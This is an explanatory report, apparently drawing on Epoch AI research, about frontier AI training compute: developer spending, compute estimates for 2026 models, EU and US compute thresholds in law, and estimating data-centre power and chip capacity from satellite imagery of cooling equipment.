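MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the FLOP used to train each released model, then converted the estimates into dollars, assuming a utilisation rate and a price per chip-hour. They matched the spending to models released about three months later to allow for the delay between training and release.

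The shares are approximate. About 40% of MiniMax's total for final runs comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost could be between $5 million and $51 million. Without its video models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%. OpenAI's $5 billion includes research compute whose cost the company spreads over several years, at $1 billion a year. Epoch AI assumes the cost is spread over two years, so it counts $2 billion. If the cost is spread over four years, OpenAI's total is $7 billion and the share for final runs falls to about 7%.

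The shares also measure spending rather than FLOP. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, while researchers fix errors or wait between runs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending. They would still account for a minority of OpenAI's FLOP unless the chips performed at least nine times as many FLOP per dollar in final runs as in other research.

By this wider measure, OpenAI's compute grew between the two models. Epoch AI estimates from projections obtained by journalists that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. It therefore thinks OpenAI probably used more compute in total to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, although training GPT-5, the better model, took less.

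The two measures suit different purposes. The final training run indicates how much compute another developer would need if it already knew the method. The wider total is closer to what a company at the frontier has to spend to find the method, but nobody can divide it cleanly among models, because the same experiments may help several models and some of the 2025 spending went towards models that came after GPT-5.

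Denain and Wu considered whether companies that follow the leaders can skip much of the experimentation, in which case final runs should take a larger share of their budgets. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai does not. Three companies are too few to show whether the prediction holds, especially when one video model accounts for much of the difference.

### Capability and compute since 2024

GPT-5 was part of a wider change in which the best models were not always those trained on the most compute. The training compute of the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, a rate that would have produced a 56-fold increase in the two and a half years after GPT-4. Epoch AI found that most of the leading models in that period, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Some models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth,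 used far more but did not clearly outperform the best.

Capability has improved faster since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A forecaster who looked only at the final training runs of the leading models would have expected slower progress.

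The difference of 8 points a year does not isolate the effect of reasoning training. Developers now put their best base models and most of their effort into reasoning models, so models without reasoning would probably have improved faster if reasoning models did not exist. Reasoning models also use more inference compute on the index's tests.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (November 2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, above the trend for reasoning models released before GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5 had scored 150 about 15 months earlier, so the best score had risen by at most 24 points, or about 19 a year. Compute may explain part of this rise if developers have returned to larger training runs, but they have not published the figures needed to check.

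### What is known about the models of 2026

Grok 4's training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, is still the largest for which Epoch AI publishes an estimate. OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives dozens of benchmark scores and a price per token, but no training compute, model size or number of chips. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman declined to discuss the model's size and architecture, but said that its training run was the company's first on more than 100,000 chips.

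That is enough for a rough test of Epoch AI's forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026) quotes Nvidia's chief executive saying the chips were Grace Blackwells, the generation after the H100. Each has a peak of 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s, so 100,000 have a combined peak of 2.5 × 10^20 FLOP/s. The table shows how many days they would need to match each estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute.

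| Utilisation | Low estimate (1.2 × 10^26 FLOP) | Middle estimate (2.7 × 10^26 FLOP) | High estimate (5.7 × 10^26 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 14 days | 31 days | 66 days |
| 20% | 29 days | 62 days | 132 days |

OpenAI has not said how long Astra's run lasted. If it took at least 90 days, the shortest likely duration of GPT-4.5's run, Astra used more compute in every case except the one that combines low utilisation with the high estimate. The speed of the chips also supports this. NVIDIA claims that its GB200 systems trained the largest model in an industry benchmark three times as fast as H100-generation systems, though as the vendor it has an interest in such comparisons.

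OpenAI also told reporters that Astra came from its largest-ever training run, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If OpenAI meant the largest in FLOP, the forecast was correct. It may have meant the largest in number of chips, but the calculation also supports the forecast, which was very probably right.

Epoch AI's broader prediction that growth in training compute would return to its earlier trend looks less successful. GPT-6 Astra appeared 18 months after GPT-4.5. Growth of fivefold a year from the middle estimate for GPT-4.5 would have raised compute 11-fold in that time, to about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 chips would have needed almost a year to do that much arithmetic at 16 bits, or about half a year if 8-bit numbers doubled their speed. For a hundredfold increase over GPT-5, like those between older GPT models,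 the same chips would have needed more than three years at 16 bits. OpenAI may have used considerably more than 100,000 chips, but probably not enough for a hundredfold increase.

The compute used in Astra's final training run may also be an especially incomplete measure of the total compute behind the model. Axios reports that Astra was the first OpenAI model to have other models play a significant part in supervising its training. The usual calculation of training compute would leave out the compute those models used.

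Outsiders have only informal guesses for other models of 2026. A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *My picture of the present in AI*, includes an estimate of about 10^27 FLOP each for Anthropic's Claude Mythos and an OpenAI model code-named Spud. The estimate assumes each company gave 300 megawatts of its computing capacity to one run. That much power supports about 200,000 H100s, which together can perform 4 × 10^20 operations a second with 8-bit numbers. Three months at 40% utilisation gives about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP.

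The arithmetic is sound, but nobody outside the companies knows the power, duration or utilisation. If each were uncertain by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, the total could be from 4 × 10^26 to 4 × 10^27 FLOP. Unless post-training makes up much of the total, the guess also conflicts with Josh You's expectation, in the article from Transformer, that no new pre-training run would reach 10^27 FLOP until 2027.

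Developers no longer publish enough to estimate the compute of individual models, so Epoch AI has begun to estimate the total compute that companies use. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes its estimates for OpenAI and four other leading developers, which combine research, training and inference. These estimates include the experiments that the final-run figures leave out, but they can't be used to determine how much compute went into any one model.

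## Compute thresholds in law

Developers of frontier models now publish little about their training compute, but several laws require them to calculate it because the amount determines their safety duties. The EU places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A 2023 US federal order set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. It is no longer in force, but California and New York have adopted the same threshold.

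### The EU's threshold

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. One chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their products. Such a model poses "systemic risk" if its capabilities could cause widespread harm, for example to public health or security. Its developer then has additional duties to test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

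A model belongs to this class if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which compute to count. They are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. As a general rule, a developer counts all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data that is not public. If a model wrote 100 samples and the developer kept the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The developer can leave out evaluations, failed experiments, training reward models, and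 training a larger model from which it distilled this one.

An operation on 8-bit numbers counts the same as one on 16-bit numbers. Operations that recompute results the chips discarded to save memory don't count. The developer's estimate is allowed to be off by up to 30%. Counting the recomputation would have raised the total for Google's PaLM by about 25%, so a disagreement over whether to include it would fall within that margin.

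The guidelines use a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, to decide which models are general-purpose. A model normally qualifies if it was trained with more than that and can generate language, images or video. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech does not qualify, because its range of tasks is too narrow.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the 10^25 threshold or learning that it will. Companies allocate their chips well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the main pre-training run begins, and to keep checking it if the estimate is below the threshold.

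The developer can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission. It has to argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities or, exceptionally, that the model has them but poses no systemic risk. It should supply actual or forecast benchmark scores. Safeguards do not help its case, because the Commission regards them as a way to manage a risk that still exists. The developer's duties continue while the Commission considers the argument and end if the Commission accepts it.

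The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* lists factors the Commission must consider, including the number of parameters and the quality or size of the training data. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a rule it adopts under powers granted in the main law. Article 51 gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for doing so.

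The chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce it since 2 August 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed other parts of the Act but not the duties for general-purpose models, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* points out. The amendments left the threshold at 10^25.

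### Thresholds in the United States

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers had to tell the government about current or planned training, report how they protected the model's parameters, and share the results of safety tests (Heim and Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the order set a lower threshold of 10^23. The protein-prediction program AlphaFold fell far below even that threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

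California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change by the developer. Developers above the threshold must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

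New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same compute threshold and revenue test and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois' SB 315 also applies to models based on their training compute.

### The case for counting compute

Heim and Koessler, writing at the Centre for the Governance of AI, accept that compute is a crude proxy for risk. They defend it as an initial filter that regulators can use to decide which models to examine more closely. They argue that compute has advantages over other measures because a developer knows it before training, outsiders can check it, and it costs little to calculate.

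The first advantage holds for pre-training, because a developer chooses the size of the model and the amount of data in advance. It is weaker for reinforcement learning, which a developer can extend after seeing early results. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much. After they wrote, the first reasoning models appeared and developers rapidly increased post-training compute, so the EU and California were right to count it too.

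Heim and Koessler note that a company that rents out chips can confirm how much compute a customer used without revealing the customer's methods. A regulator with such records would know far more than outsiders do. Precision hardly matters for GPT-4.5, because even the lowest outside estimate is above both thresholds. It matters more for GPT-5, which outside estimates put right at the American threshold. An honest developer whose compute figure was off by 30% could place such a model on either side.

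Calculating training compute adds little work because developers already need the figure for planning. A compute threshold also exempts companies with small budgets. At V3's efficiency and the chip rental price DeepSeek assumed for it, 10^25 FLOP of pre-training costs about $16 million and 10^26 about $160 million. But these costs fall as chips improve, so a fixed threshold gradually covers companies that can less easily afford the paperwork.

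### Hooker's critique

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute thresholds are shortsighted. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarizes her view that the link between training compute and risk is unstable, and that more compute does not always mean more risk. Part of a model's capability also comes from how people use it after training.

Models trained with less compute sometimes outperform models trained with more. The EU threshold covers Llama 3.1 405B but not DeepSeek-V3, which does better on most tests, and GPT-5 improved on GPT-4.5 with less compute. Heim and Koessler thought better methods might weaken the link between compute and capability gradually, giving regulators time to adjust, but reasoning training weakened it suddenly.

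These cases are stronger evidence against using compute to rank models than against using it as a filter. A filter fails only if a model that deserves scrutiny falls below the threshold, and V3 still trailed the best closed models of its time on several tests. Specialised models such as AlphaFold are a more serious gap in the filter, and Heim and Koessler would leave them to other laws.

The comparisons also measure capability, while Hooker's claim is about risk. The harm a model can do depends on who has access to it and how well society can defend itself, and test scores measure neither. Her claim that compute is a poor guide to harm is therefore plausible, but benchmark results cannot show whether it is true.

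### How a fixed threshold drifts

As methods improve, a fixed compute threshold corresponds to a different level of capability. The table shows this change for a model that took 10^25 FLOP to train in 2023, assuming efficiency grows by a factor of 1.8, 3, 5.3 or 10 a year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives 1.8 to 5.3 as the range of existing estimates.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed in 2026 to match a 2023 model of 10^25 FLOP | Years until 10^23 FLOP is enough |
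|---|---|---|
| 1.8× | 1.7 × 10^24 | 7.8 |
| 3× | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.2 |
| 5.3× | 6.7 × 10^22 | 2.8 |
| 10× | 1.0 × 10^22 | 2.0 |

The last column shows when such a model would also drop below the EU's threshold for general-purpose models. This happened in 2025 at the fastest rate and will happen around 2031 at the slowest.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b is an example of this drift. Its training compute was well below both the EU and American thresholds, but a developer using 2020 methods would have had to cross the EU threshold, and perhaps the American one, to match its MMLU score.

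As training budgets grow, more models exceed the threshold. Epoch AI identified xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10^26 FLOP. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected 10 such models by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. These totals cover notable models, a category that includes models with record results, many citations or wide use.

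To make the projection, Epoch AI estimated the compute of the largest training run in each future year from trends in spending, chip prices and training time. It then assumed that the compute of other models would be distributed below that maximum much as it had been since 2010. The result depends heavily on how many developers stay near the frontier and how much they spend. If investment levels off at clusters costing $30 billion, the total for 2030 is 61. If it reaches $1 trillion and many developers take part, the total is 528.

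The central projection may be too high for the first few years. It assumes that the compute of the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, but OpenAI's shift to reasoning training broke that pattern with GPT-5. However, a law that counted variants of a model separately would cover more models than projected. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as one model, for example, because R1 started from V3. The EU rules count models in a similar way, treating everything a developer builds on one large pre-training run as the same model.

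Lower thresholds already cover many more models. When it made the projection, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10^23 FLOP. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP in the following months.

How lawmakers should adjust a compute threshold depends on its purpose. To keep covering models as capable as those trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2023, they would have to lower it to about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP by 2026 if algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year. If the threshold is meant to cover only models close to the largest, it would have to rise with frontier compute, from 10^25 to 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP over the same period at fivefold growth a year. The two resulting thresholds differ by a factor of about 3,400, which is three years' growth in effective compute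 (15^3).

The AI Act gives reasons both for and against raising the compute threshold over time. It defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the European Commission confirms that this level rises over time. But the Act's purpose is to prevent harm, and a model that could help someone make a weapon in 2023 does not become harmless just because a better one exists. Society may adapt, for instance by fixing the software flaws that older models can find. Heim and Koessler count such adaptation as a reason to raise a threshold, along with evidence that the models just above it pose little risk.

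### What the rules leave out

The EU lets developers exclude the compute used to train a distilled model's teacher. DeepSeek, for example, trained a small Qwen model on answers from R1. The compute Alibaba used to pre-train the Qwen model counts toward the final model's total, because the final model builds on those parameters. The compute used to train R1 can be left out, although including it would raise the total nearly sixfold.

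In this case both totals are below 10^25, but the exclusion could decide the classification of a model with a larger teacher. The exclusion is practical because a company that distils a rival's model usually doesn't know how much compute the rival used. New York's legislature took a different approach in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million.

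The EU count also excludes reward models. It includes the compute used to generate synthetic data unless the data are public, but Epoch AI notes that Biden's order did not count this compute.

Tools add to a model's capability without further training. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, makes a Claude model a much better coding assistant by connecting it to a programmer's files and software. Training-compute thresholds cannot account for this improvement or for how long a reasoning model works on each answer.

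Ansari's review of September 2026 compared the EU Act, Biden's order and Britain's voluntary code for frontier AI, and found that none of them imposes a duty tied to inference. The review did not compare the state laws, though SB 53 also defines its threshold by training alone. The finding needs qualifying for the EU because, although the Act does not use inference compute to select models, it requires developers to assess a selected model's risks for as long as it is in use. Developers who contest a classification should also tell the Commission which tools they expect the model to use.

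A threshold for inference would be hard to write. A training run is one large project that a company plans in advance, whereas inference consists of many separate requests, often sent by other programs. Monitoring these requests also raises privacy problems that monitoring a training run does not.

Ansari instead examined 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or restricting how people use AI models, and judged that 15 rely on technology that a major provider already uses. A second person re-rated seven of them and gave five the same rating. The ratings cover whether the technology exists, which is easier to establish than whether it would work against someone determined to defeat it. Ansari found none of the mechanisms adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself, and many lose their effectiveness when people run open-weight models on their own computers.

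### Updating the number

The Commission can change the EU threshold by delegated act, so updating it is legally the simplest remedy. Governments have mostly asked for a higher threshold. According to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025), France and Germany wanted to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's plans for the year, but Bertuzzi reported that by April the Commission had not committed to a change.

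Raising the threshold to 10^26 would match the American laws and exempt models such as Llama 3.1 405B, which newer models have long surpassed. It would also let stronger models than before escape scrutiny. Lowering it to 3.7 × 10^23 would keep pace with a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, but the Commission might have to deal with hundreds of models, many less capable than GPT-4.

A threshold in effective compute would correct directly for better methods. Heim and Koessler agree that it would track risk more closely, but they consider effective compute much harder to measure. Estimates of the efficiency gain differ so much that a developer could not know in advance whether the law applied to it. Epoch AI points out that a new number would also not correct for the shift of compute from pre-training to other kinds of training and to inference.

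### Thresholds that follow the largest models

A relative threshold would cover models trained with at least some fraction of the largest run's compute, such as a tenth. Its main advantage is that it would keep the regulator's workload stable. In the central scenario of the Epoch AI projection, 11 notable models in 2030 have more than a tenth of the largest model's compute, with a range of 3 to 56 in the other two scenarios. By then, 235 models have passed 10^26 in the central scenario.

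The EU already uses a relative rule for companies that modify someone else's model. Such a company takes on a developer's duties if its changes use more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. This works because the original model's training compute is a fixed number.

A threshold based on the world's largest training run would be harder to apply, because the developer of that run may keep its size secret. Regulators could collect the figure in confidence and publish a new threshold each year. But a relative threshold would not maintain a fixed level of safety, because models just below it would become more capable as the largest run grew and methods improved.

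### Judging companies and capabilities

Epoch AI also suggests regulating whole organisations, which avoids arguments over how to divide compute between models. A test based on total spending would include the experiments, teacher models and reward models that a count for one model leaves out, and it would still work if training methods changed again. Revenue is even easier to verify, because companies already report it to tax authorities.

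Either test can miss a small company with unusually good methods, or a well-funded one that sells little. In California and New York, a developer has the heavier duties only if it meets both the revenue test and the compute threshold. The revenue test therefore narrows the law and does not extend it to capable models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. To cover such models, lawmakers would have to apply the duties to developers that met either one.

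Capability tests measure what regulators care about more directly than compute does. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes using compute to select which models to examine, then using capability test results to decide which safety measures a developer needs. To set the pass mark, someone first has to decide how much risk is acceptable and work out which capabilities would exceed it. US aviation rules, for example, allow a failure that prevents safe flight no more than once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can yet estimate AI risks with similar confidence, so Koessler and colleagues would use risk estimates to help set the pass mark, but not as the only basis for it.

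This is the most convincing of the remedies because it uses compute only as a first filter, a role that suits it fairly well. The filter can be broad if the models it selects face a test rather than an expensive set of safeguards. Heim and Koessler would still allow some precautions based on compute alone, provided that regulators can remove them if tests show they are unnecessary. But a model's test score can depend heavily on its inference budget and tools, so a regulator would have to specify both and repeat the tests when better tools appear.

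Testing only the models that exceed a compute threshold also misses dangerous models trained with less compute. The European Commission could fill this gap in the EU by using its power to designate models below the threshold, but only if someone notices them, which usually happens after their release.

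## Data-centre power as a measure of AI progress

A regulator can order a developer to report its training compute, but everyone else has to rely on what they can observe. The most visible sign of a company's computing capacity is the electrical power of its data centres, so companies and journalists often describe AI capacity in gigawatts (GW), or billions of watts. According to Epoch AI, one gigawatt is about enough to power a city the size of San Diego.

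Power became a common unit partly because it limits construction. Ostrovsky reports that AI companies have struggled to connect to the grid and have turned to generating their own electricity, typically from natural gas. xAI used this approach to bring a 140-megawatt (MW) data centre online in 122 days.

Companies also announce their data-centre power in gigawatts, which lets them advertise their size without saying which chips they have or what they train on them. OpenAI has disclosed that the capacity of the data centres it rents tripled from 0.2 to 0.6 GW during 2024, then tripled again to reach 1.9 GW by the close of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), an internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic at 1.4 GW at the end of 2025.

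Outsiders can check such claims because a large AI data centre is hard to hide. A rack of 72 Nvidia chips draws over 100 kilowatts, around ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, and the cooling equipment usually stands on the roof or beside the building, where satellites can photograph it.

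### Estimating a site from its cooling equipment

Epoch AI finds sites through news reports, permits and satellite images. Large cooling units, rows of backup generators and a nearby substation distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. Analysts then count the cooling units and their fans and measure the fans' diameter. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, converts these measurements into the heat each unit can remove. Two formulas turn the heat into power:

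IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the electricity that the servers and network equipment can draw. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of facility power to IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for most others.

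One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow listed in a permit, 144,480 gallons a minute, provides a check. The industry usually assumes that every three gallons a minute can remove 4,396 watts of heat, which gives 212 MW.

The next step is to convert IT power into chips:

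number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × 1.74)

The factor of 1.74, which comes from the specifications of an Nvidia rack, covers the other processors, memory and network equipment that the AI chips need. With a PUE of 1.2 to 1.4 as well, the chips themselves get 41 to 48% of a site's power. If nobody has disclosed the type of chip, Epoch AI infers it from what the owner was buying about three months earlier. It then calculates the site's capacity in H100-equivalents (the number of H100s that would match it) by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed with 8-bit numbers and dividing by the H100's 1.98 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

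Company documents can replace some of these steps. Colossus 2, in Memphis, belongs to SpaceXAI, which was called xAI before it became part of SpaceX. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) uses a SpaceX filing that describes a first cluster of about 110,000 GB200 chips and 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI takes this to mean the servers' power and adds 14% for other IT equipment, which gives 239 MW. A satellite image from September 2025 showed 121 chillers, enough to cool about 200 MW. At 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s each, the chips have the computing power of about 278,000 H100s.

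SpaceX then described a second cluster of 110,000 chips and 220 MW, followed by an expansion of at least 220,000 chips and 400 MW. Adding these and the same 14% gives 946 MW of IT power and 1.11 million H100-equivalents by June 2026. Estimates for that time based on the cooling equipment (about 850 MW) and the power supply (about 900 MW) were both within about 10% of the figure from the filing.

Most estimates are less certain. Epoch AI thinks about 80% of its figures for IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying the equipment can cause larger errors. Analysts once mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft building in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Standard Amazon buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, so analysts can't estimate their power from cooling equipment and have to use permits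 and other records. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that Epoch AI's public method does not explain in detail how to analyse the images, which makes the estimates harder to reproduce.

### How fast power and computing capacity have grown

The table compares several trends, all as yearly growth rates.

| Quantity | Period | Growth per year |
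|---|---|---|
| Power of leading AI supercomputers | 2019–2025 | 2.0× |
| Performance of leading AI supercomputers | 2019–2025 | 2.5× |
| Computing capacity of the largest AI data centre | since August 2024 | 3.3× |
| Power of the data centres OpenAI rents | end of 2023 to end of 2025 | 3.1× |
| OpenAI's computing capacity | end of 2023 to end of 2025 | 4.1× |
| Computing capacity of AI chips sold each quarter | since 2024 | 2.5× |
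| Google's total electricity use | 2021–2025 | 1.2× |

Computing capacity has grown faster than power because newer chips do more arithmetic per joule. Rahman found that the energy efficiency of leading chips improves by about 40% a year, doubling every two years. The supercomputer figures imply a slower gain of about 25% a year (2.5 ÷ 2.0), partly because the largest systems do not always use the most efficient chips.

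OpenAI's figures imply a gain of about 33% a year, but they do not independently confirm Rahman's rate, because Epoch AI calculated OpenAI's computing capacity from its power and the specifications of the chips it probably used.

In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Josh You found that the capacity of newly sold chips has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 was new. These figures track quarterly sales, which can slow while the total stock of chips still grows quickly. The same newsletter that reported OpenAI's memo estimated that the world's stock tripled in 2025, to about 20 million H100-equivalents sold.

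Total electricity use is harder to establish. Epoch AI lists 99 AI data centres with a combined IT power of 15.7 GW, or 20.4 GW including cooling and other overhead. The average draw of such sites is typically 60 to 80% of their capacity, because chips are sometimes idle and need maintenance. At that rate, the 99 sites would use 107 to 143 terawatt-hours (billions of kilowatt-hours) a year.

The list covers an estimated 45% of the world's AI computing capacity (90% interval 30–78%). If the remaining chips are as efficient as those the list covers, AI data centres worldwide have a power capacity of about 45 GW (interval 26–68 GW). This agrees with Ostrovsky's statement that AI uses tens of gigawatts globally. In the United States, AI still accounts for only a few per cent of annual electricity consumption, less than air conditioning.

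Axios' *The AI boom tests the limits of growth* calls electricity demand the clearest measure of the AI industry's expansion. That is reasonable if expansion means physical size, though a company's total electricity use can hide how fast its AI use is growing. Google's total grew by only about 24% a year between 2021 and 2025 (more than 140% overall) because it also includes older services such as search and video.

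### Colossus 2 and New Carlisle

Data centres with more power do not always seem to have more computing capacity. Two of the largest are Colossus 2 and New Carlisle, an Indiana site that Amazon built for Anthropic. Common figures are 946 MW and 1.5 million H100-equivalents for Colossus 2, and about 1.1 GW and 700,000 H100-equivalents for New Carlisle. On these figures, Colossus 2 has less power but more than twice the computing capacity.

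But the figures mix dates and definitions of power. Colossus 2's 946 MW is IT power and corresponds to 1.11 million H100-equivalents. The figure of 1.5 million comes from a later estimate, which also raised the site's IT power to 1,246 MW. New Carlisle's 1.1 GW is probably facility power. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) gives the site 910 MW of IT power and 686,000 H100-equivalents for the summer of 2026, and at a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.2, 910 MW of IT power means 1,092 MW of facility power. The table uses IT power throughout and compares the sites at the same dates.

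| Date | Site | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2026 | Colossus 2 | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1,175 |
| Summer 2026 | New Carlisle | 910 | 686,000 | 754 |
| Late October 2026 | Colossus 2 | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1,175 |
| Late October 2026 | New Carlisle | 1,037 | 818,000 | 789 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,184 |
| November 2026 | New Carlisle | 1,037 | 818,000 | 789 |

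In the summer and in November, Colossus 2 led in both power and computing capacity. In late October, New Carlisle had 10% more power but Colossus 2 had 36% more computing capacity, so ranking by power gave the wrong order. The mismatch is smaller than the common figures suggest. It arises because New Carlisle uses Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do about two-thirds as much peak arithmetic per watt of IT power as the Nvidia chips in Colossus 2.

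OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is another example, with 20% less power than New Carlisle but 25% more computing capacity. Among the five largest sites by power in November, these are the only two whose order by power differs from their order by capacity. Capacity per megawatt varies by a factor of about 1.6 across the five, so power can reliably show which of two sites from the same period has more capacity when one has at least twice the power of the other.

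Comparisons across time are less reliable because owners keep installing better chips. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) puts the site at 237 MW and 199,000 H100-equivalents, and projects 395 MW and 904,000 H100-equivalents by the third quarter of 2028. Its power would grow 1.7-fold and its computing capacity 4.5-fold.

### What a joule of training buys over time

The gains from better chips and better training methods multiply:

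yearly gain per joule = hardware gain × algorithmic gain = 1.4 × 3 = 4.2

At this rate, a joule provides about 1,300 (4.2^5) times as much effective training compute after five years. Better chips contribute a factor of 5.4 and better methods a factor of 243.

At 40% utilisation, the chips in a training run of Grok 4's size use about 250 GWh, by the conversion in the first section. Five years of such progress would cut the energy for a run with the same effective compute to about 0.19 GWh, roughly the electricity that 18 average American households use in a year.

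The calculation assumes that the developer replaces its chips and that utilisation and facility overhead stay the same. A developer that kept its old chips would get only the 243-fold gain from better methods. Rahman's rate describes peak performance with 16-bit numbers, so if utilisation halved over the five years, the total gain would be 650-fold. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers could increase the gain by up to a factor of two, but only once.

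The algorithmic rate matters much more. Epoch AI's range for it is twofold to sixfold a year.

| Yearly gain from better methods | Yearly gain per joule | Gain per joule after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 2.8× | 170× |
| 3× | 4.2× | 1,300× |
| 6× | 8.4× | 42,000× |

The calculation also simplifies by applying one rate to every run. Some of the largest savings grow with compute, as the Transformer's did in the MIT experiment, so a small run may gain less than the table shows. It also leaves out any capability gained by spending electricity on longer answers.

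If the power of the largest systems keeps doubling each year and effective compute per unit of energy grows 4.2-fold, the effective compute they can deliver in a given time grows 8.4-fold a year (2 × 4.2). Power contributes about a third of that growth on a logarithmic scale (ln 2 ÷ ln 8.4), so tracking only gigawatts would miss the other two-thirds.

Power also doesn't measure how long a training run lasts. Doubling power and making chips 1.4 times as efficient each year would increase training compute 2.8-fold a year, but the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year. Longer runs account for much of the remaining factor of 1.8, and lower-precision arithmetic can account for some of it.

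### What peak arithmetic misses

Converting power into H100-equivalents corrects for differences in peak arithmetic between chips, but peak arithmetic is a poor guide to how many users a chip can serve, especially when it runs agents. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li compared all the AI chips sold by mid-2026 with all those sold by mid-2025. The world's capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold over that year, while its compute capacity, measured as peak 8-bit performance, grew only 2.6-fold.

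Li used Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which estimates how many requests a chip can handle at once. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), published on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, the index assumes that each request adds about 1,000 new tokens to 262,000 tokens of earlier text that the system has already processed and stored.

If a model stores 70 kilobytes of data per token, as DeepSeek-V3 does, one request would involve about 18 gigabytes. The chip's speed then depends on its memory capacity, how fast it can read that memory and how fast it can exchange data with other chips. The index includes all three factors, which FLOP/s leaves out.

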